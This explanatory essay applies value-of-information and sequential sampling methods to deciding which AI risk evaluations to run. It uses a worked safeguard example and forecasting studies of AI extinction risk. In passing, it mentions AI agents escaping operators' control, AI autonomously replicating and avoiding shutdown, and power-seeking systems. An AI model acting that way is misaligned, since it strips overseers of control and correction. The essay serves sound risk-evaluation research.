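# Allocating a limited budget of AI risk evaluations: sequential and portfolio methods

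## The allocation problem and the value of an evaluation

An AI risk evaluation gathers evidence on whether an AI system could cause a particular harm, or on how well a safeguard against that harm works. AI developers, government institutes and independent auditors run these evaluations before and after a system's release, and use the results to decide whether to release it, which safeguards to add and who should have access. The many possible harms include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, fraud, and AI agents that escape their operators' control. No evaluator has the money, staff, computing time or access to test for all of them thoroughly, so each has to decide which risks to test, how much to test each one, in what order, and when to stop. Statisticians, economists and operations researchers have worked on versions of this allocation problem since the 1940s, mostly for clinical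 trials, computer simulations and research projects. Their methods apply to AI evaluations only to the extent that the same assumptions hold.

### What evaluations cost

Most public prices are for capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do but not how dangerous that is. They still give a sense of scale. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that puts AI agents through common tests, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks by nine models on nine benchmarks. That is a little under $2 an attempt on average, but costs vary widely. Running one agent through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost as much as $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per evaluation. These prices mostly cover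 one attempt at each task, and an agent's performance can vary greatly between attempts. Running the leaderboard's tests eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, by Hugging Face's arithmetic.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repetitions per item, which require one million calls to a single model. In some agent benchmarks, a single task uses hundreds of dollars of computing. Evaluators then have to trade breadth against depth, and slow testing also leaves less time to fix any problems found. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimated that a whole programme of thorough and timely capability testing would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year".

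This cost may be small for a company that spends $50 million to $100 million training a frontier language model, the range Hugging Face gives. Outside evaluators have no such training budget, and Hugging Face names AI safety institutes among the groups that now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability.

### Four risk questions and sixteen runs

For example, a testing institute might have early access to a new model and four risk questions about it. A risk question is an uncertain quantity about an AI system or its effects whose value could change a decision. Here each question concerns one possible safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with malware. The filter prevents some harm, but it costs money to build and run and turns away some legitimate users. The uncertain quantity is the safeguard's net benefit in dollars, which is the harm it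 prevents minus all its costs. The institute's final decision for each safeguard is whether to add it, and it should do so if the net benefit is above zero.

Before any testing, the institute has a belief about each net benefit in the form of a probability distribution, called the prior. In the example, all four priors are the same normal distribution (bell curve), with a mean of minus $10 million and a standard deviation of $10 million. The institute thus expects each safeguard to do more harm than good, but gives a chance of about 16% that it has a positive net benefit. A run is one noisy observation bearing on a risk question. Here, a run returns the true net benefit plus a random error with a standard deviation of $40 million, four times that of the prior, so a single run is imprecise. The budget is 16 runs across all four questions. These numbers are invented, and choosing defensible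 ones for a real AI risk is a hard problem in itself.

Once results come in, the institute uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior distribution. When the distributions are normal, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the average result, and the weight on the results after n runs is n/(n + 16). The 16 is the variance of one run's error (40 squared) divided by the variance of the prior (10 squared), and the example uses the same number for the budget for convenience. Sixteen runs on one question therefore get the same weight as the prior. If they averaged plus $12 million, the posterior mean would be plus $1 million and the institute would add the safeguard.

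### The value of perfect information

The value of information is the expected gain in the final decision from having the evidence, before subtracting the cost of getting it. The simplest case is perfect information, an evaluation that reveals the net benefit exactly. Without any evidence, the institute leaves the safeguard out and gains nothing. With perfect information, it would still leave the safeguard out 84% of the time and gain nothing from the evaluation. In the other 16% of cases, it would add the safeguard, for an average gain of about $5.25 million. Multiplying that probability by the average gain gives a value of about $833,000 per question, or $3.3 million for all four. No evaluation of one of these questions can be worth more than $833,000 to this decision.

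All of that value comes from the cases in which the answer changes what the institute does. Powell and Ryzhov (2018) make this the central point about the value of information in *Optimal Learning*, a textbook on collecting information efficiently. An evaluation that could only confirm the existing plan is worth zero on this measure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, list other uses for evaluations, including the basic science of AI and a shared set of facts for policy debates. The calculation can include these uses only if someone names the later decisions they would improve and quantifies the improvement.

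### The value of n runs

Real runs leave some uncertainty, so the institute has to act on a posterior mean that may be wrong. Before testing starts, the institute does not know what that posterior mean will be, and the value of testing depends on how far it is likely to move from the prior mean.

Powell and Ryzhov derive two facts about the posterior mean. First, it equals the prior mean on average. If the institute expected testing to raise its estimate by $2 million, it should have raised the estimate by that amount already. Second, the prior variance equals the average variance remaining after testing plus the variance of the posterior mean, so the more uncertainty the runs remove on average, the more the estimate can be expected to move. An irrelevant observation, such as a stock index consulted to estimate the travel time on a road (Powell and Ryzhov's example), removes no uncertainty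 and leaves the estimate unchanged.

Write s(n) for the standard deviation of the change in the posterior mean that n runs will bring about. Its square is the prior variance minus the posterior variance. Averaging n runs divides the variance of the error by n, and in units of $1 million this gives

s(n)² = 100² / (100 + 1600/n) = 100 n/(n + 16), so s(n) = 10 √(n/(n + 16)).

With no runs, s(n) is zero. As the number of runs grows, s(n) approaches 10, the standard deviation of the prior, because the estimate gets ever closer to the true value.

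The institute will add the safeguard if the posterior mean turns out above zero, and its expected gain is then the posterior mean itself. Otherwise it gains nothing. The value of n runs is therefore the average of a normal variable with mean m (the prior mean, minus 10) and standard deviation s(n), counting every negative outcome as zero. That average works out as m Φ(m/s(n)) + s(n) φ(m/s(n)), which is usually written more compactly:

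V(n) = s(n) f(−|m|/s(n)), where f(z) = z Φ(z) + φ(z).

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z, e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). The ratio |m|/s(n) is the distance from the prior mean to the point where the decision changes, measured in standard deviations of the shift in the mean that testing can produce. The formula uses the absolute value of m so that it also covers a positive prior mean, when the institute would add the safeguard by default and evidence is valuable if it leads the institute not to. The function f falls very fast as the ratio grows, from 0.40 at zero to 0.083 at one, 0.0085 at two and 0.0004 at three.

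Suppose all 16 runs go to one question. Then s(16) is 7.07, the decision flips at a distance of 1.41 standard deviations, f is 0.0355, and V(16) is about $251,000. This value is the 7.9% chance that the evidence changes the decision, multiplied by an average gain of $3.2 million when it does. If each run cost as much as one PaperBench evaluation, the 16 runs would cost $152,000, which is less than V(16). As n grows, V(n) approaches 10 f(−1), or $833,000, which is the value of perfect information.

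### How the final decision changes the allocation

The institute's four decisions are separate, because adding one safeguard does not stop it from adding another. The values of the four evaluations therefore add up, and the four questions share only the budget of runs. The institute compares each safeguard with a fixed threshold, a net benefit of zero.

A developer who must pick the best of several candidates, such as one safeguard out of five, has no fixed threshold to compare them with, so the value of a run on one candidate depends on the estimates for the others. Powell and Ryzhov work through a case with five options whose estimated values are 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, with standard deviations of 4, 3, 5, 3 and 4, where a run has an error of standard deviation 1. The formula is the same, except that the distance is now measured to the best of the other options. A run on the leader has the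 highest value, 0.75, because a bad enough result would make the developer choose the runner-up instead. A run on the option estimated at 24 has a value of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for the one estimated at 26. One run is slightly less likely to lift the option at 24 past 28 (a chance of about 21%, against 24% for the option at 26), but the developer knows less about that option, so its estimate can move further. When it does pass 28, it does so by 2.8 on average, against 1.7 for the option at 26. Runs on the bottom two have values of 0.03 or less.

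Some evaluators only want to estimate a number to a required precision. Pilditch's software for evaluations stops testing a group of items when the credible interval (the range that contains the true score with, say, 97% probability) is narrower than a set width, such as five percentage points. A precision target ignores where the flipping point lies, so it can require many runs that barely help the decision. Estimating one of the institute's net benefits to within $5 million either way, with 95% probability, would take about 230 runs, over fourteen times the whole budget. It would take just as many if the prior mean were minus $50 million instead of minus $10 million, although perfect information would then be worth about fifty cents to the decision.

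Estimation is simpler, though, because each further piece of information is worth less than the one before when the penalty grows with the square of the error (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013, *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*). In the example, the first run on a question reduces the expected squared error by 5.9 (in squared millions of dollars) and the sixteenth by only 1.6, so an evaluator who wanted good estimates of all four quantities should split the runs evenly. When the goal is to choose between actions, the value of testing can be nonconcave, meaning that later runs can be worth more than the first ones. *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* (2010) analyses this difficulty.

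Evaluators of language models seldom draw these distinctions. Pilditch observes that they mostly repeat every item the same number of times, regardless of what they want to learn from it.

### Fixed plans and sequential policies

The institute could fix its allocation before the first run, for example by giving each question four runs. There are 969 ways to divide 16 runs among four questions, and a computer can quickly check them all. Alternatively, the institute could look at each result before choosing what to test next. A policy is a rule that specifies, for every possible set of results so far, what to test next or whether to stop.

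Suppose the institute has spent eight runs on the malware filter, and the results average minus $40 million. The posterior mean is now minus $20 million, with a standard deviation of about $8 million, so the remaining runs are unlikely to make the filter look worthwhile. A sequential policy can move them to another question, while a fixed plan that had assigned more runs to the filter would waste them. If checking results and switching tests takes no time or money, the best sequential policy does at least as well on average as the best fixed plan, because a fixed plan is a sequential policy that ignores the results. In practice, the institute may have to wait days for a result to be scored, or pay to switch staff and equipment between kinds of test, and then a plan with fewer decision points may do better.

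Finding the best policy is much harder than finding the best plan. Even if each run could only pass or fail, a policy would have to specify one of four choices for each of 65,535 possible histories of results. There are 4^65,535 such policies, which is too many to search through.

The usual shortcut is one-step, or myopic, allocation, which chooses each run as if it were the last before the final decision. The institute calculates the value of one more run on each question, does the run with the highest value, updates its belief and repeats. Powell and Ryzhov explain that this is convenient because the posterior after one run serves as the prior for the next, so each step is the same problem with new numbers. The shortcut can miss cases where several runs together could change a decision that no single run could.

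### Errors that more runs do not remove

Errors in AI evaluations often don't average out, although the formula for V(n) assumes that they do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on what a system can do. A success proves that the system has the capability, but a failure may just mean that the evaluators did not find the right prompt, tools or extra training. They cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one type. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt. Repeating the original test a thousand times would have made the 5% estimate more precise, but would not have shown what the model could do with better software.

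In the running example, suppose that all runs on a question share one unknown error with a standard deviation of $10 million, on top of the independent errors. The shared error adds 100 to the denominator of s(n)², so s(n)² cannot exceed 50 however many runs the institute buys. An unlimited number of runs would then be worth $251,000, the same as 16 runs without the shared error. Beyond some point, the institute would do better to spend its money on drawing out the model's full abilities than on repeating a test that misses them.

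The calculation also covers only the questions already on the list. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to overlook some threats, because attackers and AI systems are not limited to the ones that someone thought of in advance. An institute that divides its 16 runs among four questions has none left for a fifth, unless it lists the search for new threats as a separate item and guesses its value.

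## Estimating how much an AI risk question is worth answering

For each risk question, a real evaluator has to estimate the prior, the stakes, the error in a run and the cost of a run, rather than use invented values as in the running example. Cost is the easiest to estimate, because evaluators can look up the price of earlier tests or pay for a small pilot. Repeating the pilot also shows how much results vary between runs, but not any error that all the runs share. The prior and the stakes are harder to estimate because they concern harms that are rare or have never happened.

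*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, sorts the available evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgement. Benchmarks and other experiments can show that a capability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Historical records cover real damage, but people report incidents selectively, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Experts can estimate any quantity, but collecting their estimates is slow and open to bias, and they struggle without data to calibrate against. A prior for the most severe AI risks will therefore rest largely on judgement.

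### What would change a forecaster's mind

An evaluator can ask people how much a given result would change their beliefs. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record on short-term forecasts. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot.

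A team of question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria for a yes or a no. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick forecasts and other ratings to pick a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating the probability of a yes and the probability of extinction given a yes.

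The researchers call their measure the value of information, but it involves no decision. It measures how far an answer would move a belief, so informativeness is a better name for it here. Write U for extinction and c for a yes. If an answer moves the probability of U from p to q, the size of the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

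D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

D is zero when the forecast stays the same and grows as it moves away. Weighting the two possible answers by their probabilities gives the informativeness of the question:

I = P(c) D(P(U|c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) D(P(U|not c), P(U)).

A question that settled U itself would have the maximum possible score, H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p is P(U). H is the entropy of U, which measures the forecaster's total uncertainty about it. The percentage of maximum value of information is I/H, the share of that uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. Dividing by H makes scores comparable between a forecaster who gives extinction a 0.1% chance and one who gives it a 20% chance and so has far more uncertainty to remove.

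One of the questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would be keeping a substantial number of people from their money, from voting, from moving freely, from the internet, or from housing or jobs. One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1%, gave this event a 0.5% chance, and raised extinction to 10% if it happened. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.1%, so the probability of extinction without the event is (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%)/99.5%, or about 0.05%. D is then 0.367 for a yes and 0.00015 for a no, which makes I about 0.00198. H is 0.00791, so the question's score is 25% of the maximum for this forecaster. More than nine-tenths of that score comes from the yes answer, which the forecaster considered only 0.5% likely.

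The question's average score across all eight superforecasters was 3.55%, so the other seven must have averaged only about 0.5%. The top question, at 6.34%, also owed its rank to one superforecaster's strong opinion. It was whether by 2050 AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people and an expert panel would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat.

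The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The highest score, 0.28%, went to the question of whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The ninefold figure depends partly on the forecaster in the worked example. If the disempowerment question had scored the 0.5% that the other seven forecasters gave it, the ratio would have been about six.

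McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the scores of individual questions. The scores came from only eight superforecasters, who had to make conditional forecasts about unlikely events decades away, and no difference between any two questions was statistically significant. Some superforecasters also changed their views. Between July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, one raised their probability of extinction from 1% to 4.2% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%. The quick first screen may have discarded good questions, because one picked at random from its bottom half came second among the 2030 questions when a separate group of experts rated them. The process also took so much labour that McCaslin and colleagues recommend it only for high-value topics with large research budgets.

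They suggested that language models could take over some of the work. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, requires models to generate near-term questions whose answers would help two disagreeing forecasters agree. Even if models made questions easier to produce, an evaluator would still need credible conditional forecasts to rank them.

### Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

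The Forecasting Research Institute also looked at which evidence could narrow the disagreement about AI risk. In an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their beliefs the most in expectation. Neither group moved much towards the other, and at the end the median sceptic gave existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 0.12% chance, while the median concerned participant gave it 20%.

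One of the strongest cruxes was whether, by 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities) or a similar group would find that an AI system had capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly doubted theoretical arguments, but said a real demonstration would change their view. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one.

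This supports spending on such evaluations, although no single result was likely to settle the dispute. Resolving one of the top short-term cruxes would close the gap by about 5% on average, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants. These forecasts are more than three years old, and the researchers did not know how strongly the answers to different cruxes were correlated, which affects how much we would learn from several results together.

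Another problem with using conditional forecasts in decisions is that they mix what an event reveals about AI with what people would do in response. The experts in *Conditional Trees* thought extinction almost twice as likely if AI systems shut people out of bank accounts or elections, and a reader of the study asked why such a shock would not lower the risk by spurring governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration would lower its estimate after a series of deadly warning shots, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

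An evaluator choosing safeguards has to separate these effects because it needs to know the expected harm under each possible action. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly says that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how decisions affect outcomes. It recommends asking how forecasts would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

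### Severity, informativeness and decision value

The most severe risk is not always the one most worth testing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks 24 risks by severity, based on a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The panel rated each risk from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage). Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, tied for first place at 3.49. The panel estimated that if organisations kept to their existing practices, dangerous capabilities would have a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a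 10% chance.

Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. An evaluator could still try to use them to estimate the dollars at stake. If dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, a filter that removes a thousandth of that risk prevents $21.5 million in expected harm. A filter that removes half as much prevents $10.75 million. If each costs $20 million, the institute should add only the more effective one. The decision depends on the fraction of the risk that a filter removes, which the severity ranking does not estimate. The panel also rated a scenario with "pragmatic mitigations", but that scenario combines many measures. The conversion to dollars is also rough. Taken literally, the two thresholds for catastrophe equate one death with $100,000 in damage, and the authors warn that such thresholds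 may not be equivalent.

The ranking also includes risks that evaluating one model can hardly measure. Competitive dynamics is at the top, but testing a chatbot reveals little about how fast its developer's rivals will move.

Severe events can be uninformative about a given outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* repository gives the example of a forecaster who sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happens, so the cyberattack question has zero informativeness. A government deciding how much to spend on hospital computer security might still value the answer highly.

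An informative question can likewise be worthless for a decision. The superforecaster for whom one question captured 25% of the maximum might be considering a policy that would eliminate the risk of extinction. The policy is worth adopting if the probability of extinction is greater than the policy's cost as a fraction of the loss from extinction. If that fraction is 20%, the forecaster would reject the policy now, at 0.1%, and would still reject it after a yes, at 10%, so the answer is worth nothing. If the fraction is 1%, the informativeness score is still 25%, but a yes would lead the forecaster to adopt the policy. The question is then worth 0.5% × (10% − 1%), or 0.045% of the loss from extinction, which is nearly half the value of perfect information.

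Now suppose the institute is considering a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. It expects a net benefit of $1 billion, with a standard deviation of $200 million, so it plans to add the filter. This would be a mistake only if the net benefit were negative, which is more than five standard deviations below the mean. By the value formula in the previous section, perfect information is worth about $11, compared with $833,000 for the malware filter. If the law requires the filter whatever the result, the evaluation is worth nothing for this decision, however dangerous the model is and however much the result would reveal about it. The evaluation could still be valuable for another open decision, such as whether to limit the model's biology features to vetted researchers.

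Greater severity raises the value of testing when the decision is in doubt. If the mean and standard deviation of the malware question were both a hundred times as large, perfect information would be worth a hundred times as much, or $83 million.

### Getting the inputs from a risk model

A quantitative risk model divides the path from an AI capability to a harm into parts that are easier to estimate. Jackson and colleagues compare two approaches. In the scenario-based approach, analysts estimate how often attackers make an attempt, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Experts judge how far a given benchmark score should raise these numbers, and a computer combines thousands of random draws into a distribution of annual damage. The other approach estimates whether a risk has crossed a threshold. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probability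 of each depends on the ones that feed into it. Running either kind of model with and without a safeguard could give the institute a prior for the safeguard's net benefit.

The institute can also use a model to decide what to test, by checking whether knowing each parameter's true value would change the final decision. Suppose attackers attempt 1,000 malware attacks a year, access to the AI system raises their chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, and each success causes $4 million in damage. The system then adds five successful attacks, or $20 million in damage. A filter that stops half of these added attacks prevents $10 million in damage. If the filter costs $20 million, its expected net benefit is minus $10 million, as in the running example.

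The number of attempts might be anywhere from 500 to 1,500. The filter would then prevent between $5 million and $15 million in damage, which is less than its $20 million cost across the whole range, so learning the number of attempts would be worth nothing by itself. The increase in the attackers' success rate might be 0.3 percentage points with 90% probability and 2.3 points with 10% probability, which averages 0.5. At 2.3 points, the filter would prevent $46 million in damage, for a net benefit of $26 million. Finding out which increase is correct is therefore worth 10% of $26 million, or $2.6 million a year, before subtracting the cost of the test.

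An ordinary sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the model's output changes when a parameter changes, would show the number of attempts to be important, because varying it can triple the damage prevented. Checking one parameter at a time can also miss combinations. If the damage per attack could be as high as $6 million, learning that it is that high would not change the decision by itself, but it would make the filter worth adding if there were also 1,500 attempts.

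Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. A system that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. Modelling these connections is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. In the example, more people may attempt attacks when AI makes success more likely. If so, expected damage is higher than the product of the averages, and the estimate of minus $10 million understates the filter's value.

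Nobody can check the risk models against the catastrophes they describe, because those have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. Small changes in poorly known inputs can produce large changes in the output. Most models also cover only some of the ways that harm could occur, so their estimates may be lower bounds. Workshop participants thought that the estimates were often good enough for comparing mitigations but not for showing that a system is safe. Some researchers use language models in place of the experts who supply the parameters. This saves money, but the parameters then come from the same kind of system whose risks the risk model is meant to measure.

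Some parts of a model can be checked. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing its estimates with randomised trials, such as those that measure how much better novice hackers do with access to an AI system. In the malware example, the institute would pay most to learn the size of that improvement.

### Disputed priors

The sceptics and the concerned experts in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about the probability of catastrophe by a factor of more than 150. A critic could object that with disagreements this large, an evaluator can justify almost any testing budget by choosing whose prior to use. The prior matters as much in the running example, where lowering the prior mean for the malware filter from minus $10 million to minus $30 million would reduce the value of perfect information from $833,000 to less than $4,000.

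The usual reply is to run the calculation under several priors and check whether the ranking of the questions stays the same. The best way to divide a fixed budget depends on the questions' relative values, which can be stable even when the dollar amounts are not. Suppose the institute compares the malware filter with a fraud filter whose prior has a mean of minus $5 million and a standard deviation of $5 million. Perfect information is worth $833,000 for malware and $417,000 for fraud. Someone more worried about AI might raise both means by $10 million, which increases the malware value to $4 million and leaves the fraud value at $417,000. Someone less worried might lower both means by $10 million, which reduces the values to $85,000 for malware and less than $2,000 for fraud. The malware question ranks first under all three sets of priors, but its value varies by a factor of 47, so whether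 it is worth the cost of testing depends heavily on the prior.

The ranking can also reverse. If the fraud filter is replaced with one that has a mean of plus $10 million and a standard deviation of $10 million, the institute would add the new filter by default, and the two questions start out equal in value. Raising both means by $10 million then makes the malware question 47 times as valuable as the filter question, and lowering both by $10 million makes it one forty-seventh as valuable. A general disagreement about how dangerous AI is will therefore tend to change the ranking when the institute would add some safeguards by default and leave out others.

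Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several risk models with different assumptions and comparing their outputs. Two models can give very different estimates of annual damage but still rank the same safeguards as best, and this shared ranking may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of either estimate. The shared ranking is less reassuring if both models are based on the judgments of the same few experts, who could be wrong in the same way.

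The data in *Conditional Trees* allow a rough test of whether groups with different estimates of the risk rank questions similarly. The superforecasters, who put extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts, who put it at 17%, both rated 13 of the questions. The rank correlation between their average scores is about 0.03, where 1 would mean an identical order. Whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 was the third most informative question for the experts and the twelfth for the superforecasters. Some of this disagreement is noise, because few people rated each question, and the scores measure informativeness, not value for any decision. But evaluators cannot assume that people will agree on the ranking.

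Both groups ranked two questions highly. The question about AI systems shutting people out of bank accounts and elections ranked first for the superforecasters and fifth for the experts. The question of whether developers would have to shut down an expensive AI system because it was seeking power ranked third and fourth, respectively. An institute that answers to both groups could start with questions like these without deciding who is right about extinction. When only one group values a question, the decision to test it depends on whose prior the institute uses, and the institute should say whose it used.

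## Why a small amount of testing can be worth nothing

After the institute sets a prior for each question, it has to decide how to divide its runs among the questions. Giving every question a few runs can waste the whole budget, because evidence too weak to change a decision has no value for that decision.

Suppose an institute thinks there is a 5% chance that a model can carry out a cyberattack unaided, and would restrict access if it thought the chance was above 50%. A test run comes out positive 70% of the time if the model has the ability and 30% of the time if it doesn't. One positive result raises the probability from 5% to 11%, three in a row raise it to 40%, and a fourth raises it to 61%. No results from three runs would change what the institute does, so three runs are worth nothing. Moscarini and Smith (2002) note in *The Law of Large Demand for Information* that small samples can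 be worthless until there are enough observations to cross the decision threshold.

### The S-shaped value curve

In the running example, a single run could change the decision, because a normally distributed error can be arbitrarily large. But the run gets only 1/17 of the weight in the posterior mean, and the prior gets the rest, so the run would have to return more than $160 million to lift the malware filter's posterior mean above zero. The institute expects a result of minus $10 million, with a standard deviation of about $41 million, so the chance of a result that high is about 1 in 53,000. The average gain when it happens is about $530,000, which makes the run worth about $10. Even $10 is doubtful, because a result that extreme would more likely come from a broken test than from an excellent filter.

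With four runs, the average only has to exceed plus $40 million. The chance of that is 1.3%, and the four runs are worth $19,700. The formula for V(n) gives these values for other numbers of runs:

| Runs on one question | Value | Average value per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 |
| 2 | $1,270 | $640 |
| 4 | $19,700 | $4,900 |
| 8 | $97,600 | $12,200 |
| 12 | $180,000 | $15,000 |
| 16 | $251,000 | $15,700 |
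| 32 | $435,000 | $13,600 |
| 64 | $592,000 | $9,300 |

The value rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off towards $833,000, the value of perfect information. The eighth and ninth runs add the most, about $21,300 each, and the hundredth adds about $1,400. The slow start makes the curve nonconcave. After the eighth run it is concave, with each run adding less than the one before.

Differentiating V(n) twice shows where the slow start ends for any question with a normal prior and normal errors:

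n* = (k/8) (d² − 1 + √(d⁴ + 14d² + 1)).

Here k is the variance of one run's error divided by the variance of the prior, and d is the distance from the prior mean to the decision threshold in prior standard deviations. The malware filter has k = 16 and d = 1, so n* is 8. If the prior mean were twice as far from zero, n* would be about 23. If a run's error had a standard deviation of $10 million instead of $40 million, k would be 1 and n* would be half a run, so every run after the first would be worth less than the one before.

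How fast the curve levels off depends on what the truth could be. If there are finitely many possibilities, Moscarini and Smith prove that the value of one more run eventually falls exponentially. In the running example, the value falls more slowly, to roughly a quarter each time the number of runs doubles, because the true net benefit may be so close to zero that it takes a huge number of runs to tell whether it is positive or negative.

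### Spreading or concentrating the runs

Putting all 16 runs on one of the four questions is worth $251,000, more than any other division. Eight runs on each of two questions are worth $195,000, and four runs on each of the four are worth about $79,000 (4 × $19,700). The average value per run rises until the seventeenth run, so a study with fewer than 16 runs is worth less than $15,700 a run, and a set of such studies that uses 16 runs in total must be worth less than $251,000. This argument requires separate decisions and independent questions, since a run that bears on several questions would count towards all of them.

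Spreading the sixteen runs evenly across all four questions protects the institute very little. With four runs on each question, there is about a 5% chance that the results change any of the four decisions, compared with 7.9% when all sixteen runs go to one question and the other three are left untested.

The best plan covers more questions as the budget grows. With 32 runs, it is 16 on each of two questions, worth $503,000, compared with $435,000 for putting all 32 on one question and $390,000 for putting eight on each of four. With 64 runs, the institute should divide them equally among all four questions. *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* reports the same pattern for an evaluator who has to pick the best of many identical-looking candidates, finding that it is often better to ignore some of them than to test all of them a little.

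The curve also changes how the institute should respond to other people's testing. If another laboratory promises to share seven runs on the malware filter, the institute's single run becomes the eighth, and its value rises from $10 to $21,300. *Free Information Acquisition* (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2023) challenges the conventional wisdom that promising people free information makes them buy less.

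### The Radner-Stiglitz theorem

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave general conditions for a worthless start in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). They use a number θ for the amount of information, where zero means that the signal reveals nothing. There are finitely many possible states of the world s and signals y, and q(y|s, θ) is the probability of signal y in state s. The theorem has two conditions:

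- Each probability q(y|s, θ) is differentiable in θ at zero, so information does not arrive too abruptly.
- Some optimal decision rule changes continuously as θ falls to zero, where it prescribes one action, a₀, whatever the signal.

Under these conditions, the marginal value of information at θ = 0 is zero. The reason is that when θ is tiny, the decision maker does a₀, or something very close to it, after every signal. To a first approximation, more information then changes only how often each signal appears. If μ(s) is the prior probability of state s, u(a₀, s) is the payoff from a₀ in that state and q′ is the derivative of q with respect to θ, then

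V′(0) = Σₛ μ(s) u(a₀, s) Σᵧ q′(y|s, 0).

The probabilities of the signals in a given state always add up to one, so their derivatives add up to zero, and V′(0) is also zero. If larger amounts of information are useful, the value of information must rise more steeply later than at the start.

A small change in price can therefore cause a large jump in how much testing is worth buying. If the institute had no fixed budget, it should buy no runs on the malware filter at slightly more than $15,700 each. If each cost slightly less, it should buy about 17 at once, and there is no price at which it should buy only three or four.

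*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) extends the theorem to infinitely many states and signals, under a stronger smoothness condition. It also shows that changing the units used to measure information does not remove the problem. If the first small amount of information has a positive cost and no marginal value, buying a little is a loss in any units.

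Their examples show how the theorem can fail. If the decision maker is initially indifferent between two actions, the slightest evidence can tip the choice, so even a little information has value. Another exception is a signal that appears rarely but settles the question when it does. A small amount of such information gives a small chance of certainty, which has positive value from the start.

*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends only on the evidence, not on the decision maker's preferences. The condition uses the rate at which signals begin to distinguish between states as information increases from zero. If this initial rate is zero, the marginal value of information at the start is zero for every decision maker. If it is positive, then under general assumptions there is some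 decision for which the first small amount of information is valuable.

The running example doesn't meet the smoothness condition. Chade and Schlee point out that repeated observations with normal errors distinguish between the states very quickly at first. Accordingly, s(n) grows with the square root of n when n is small, so its slope at zero is infinite. The value curve still starts flat because the prior mean is a full standard deviation from the threshold, and f falls towards zero faster than s(n) rises. If the prior mean were exactly at the threshold, the curve would start with an infinite slope. An evaluator therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether a small test is worthless, and has to calculate V(n) for the question at hand.

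### How to measure the amount of information

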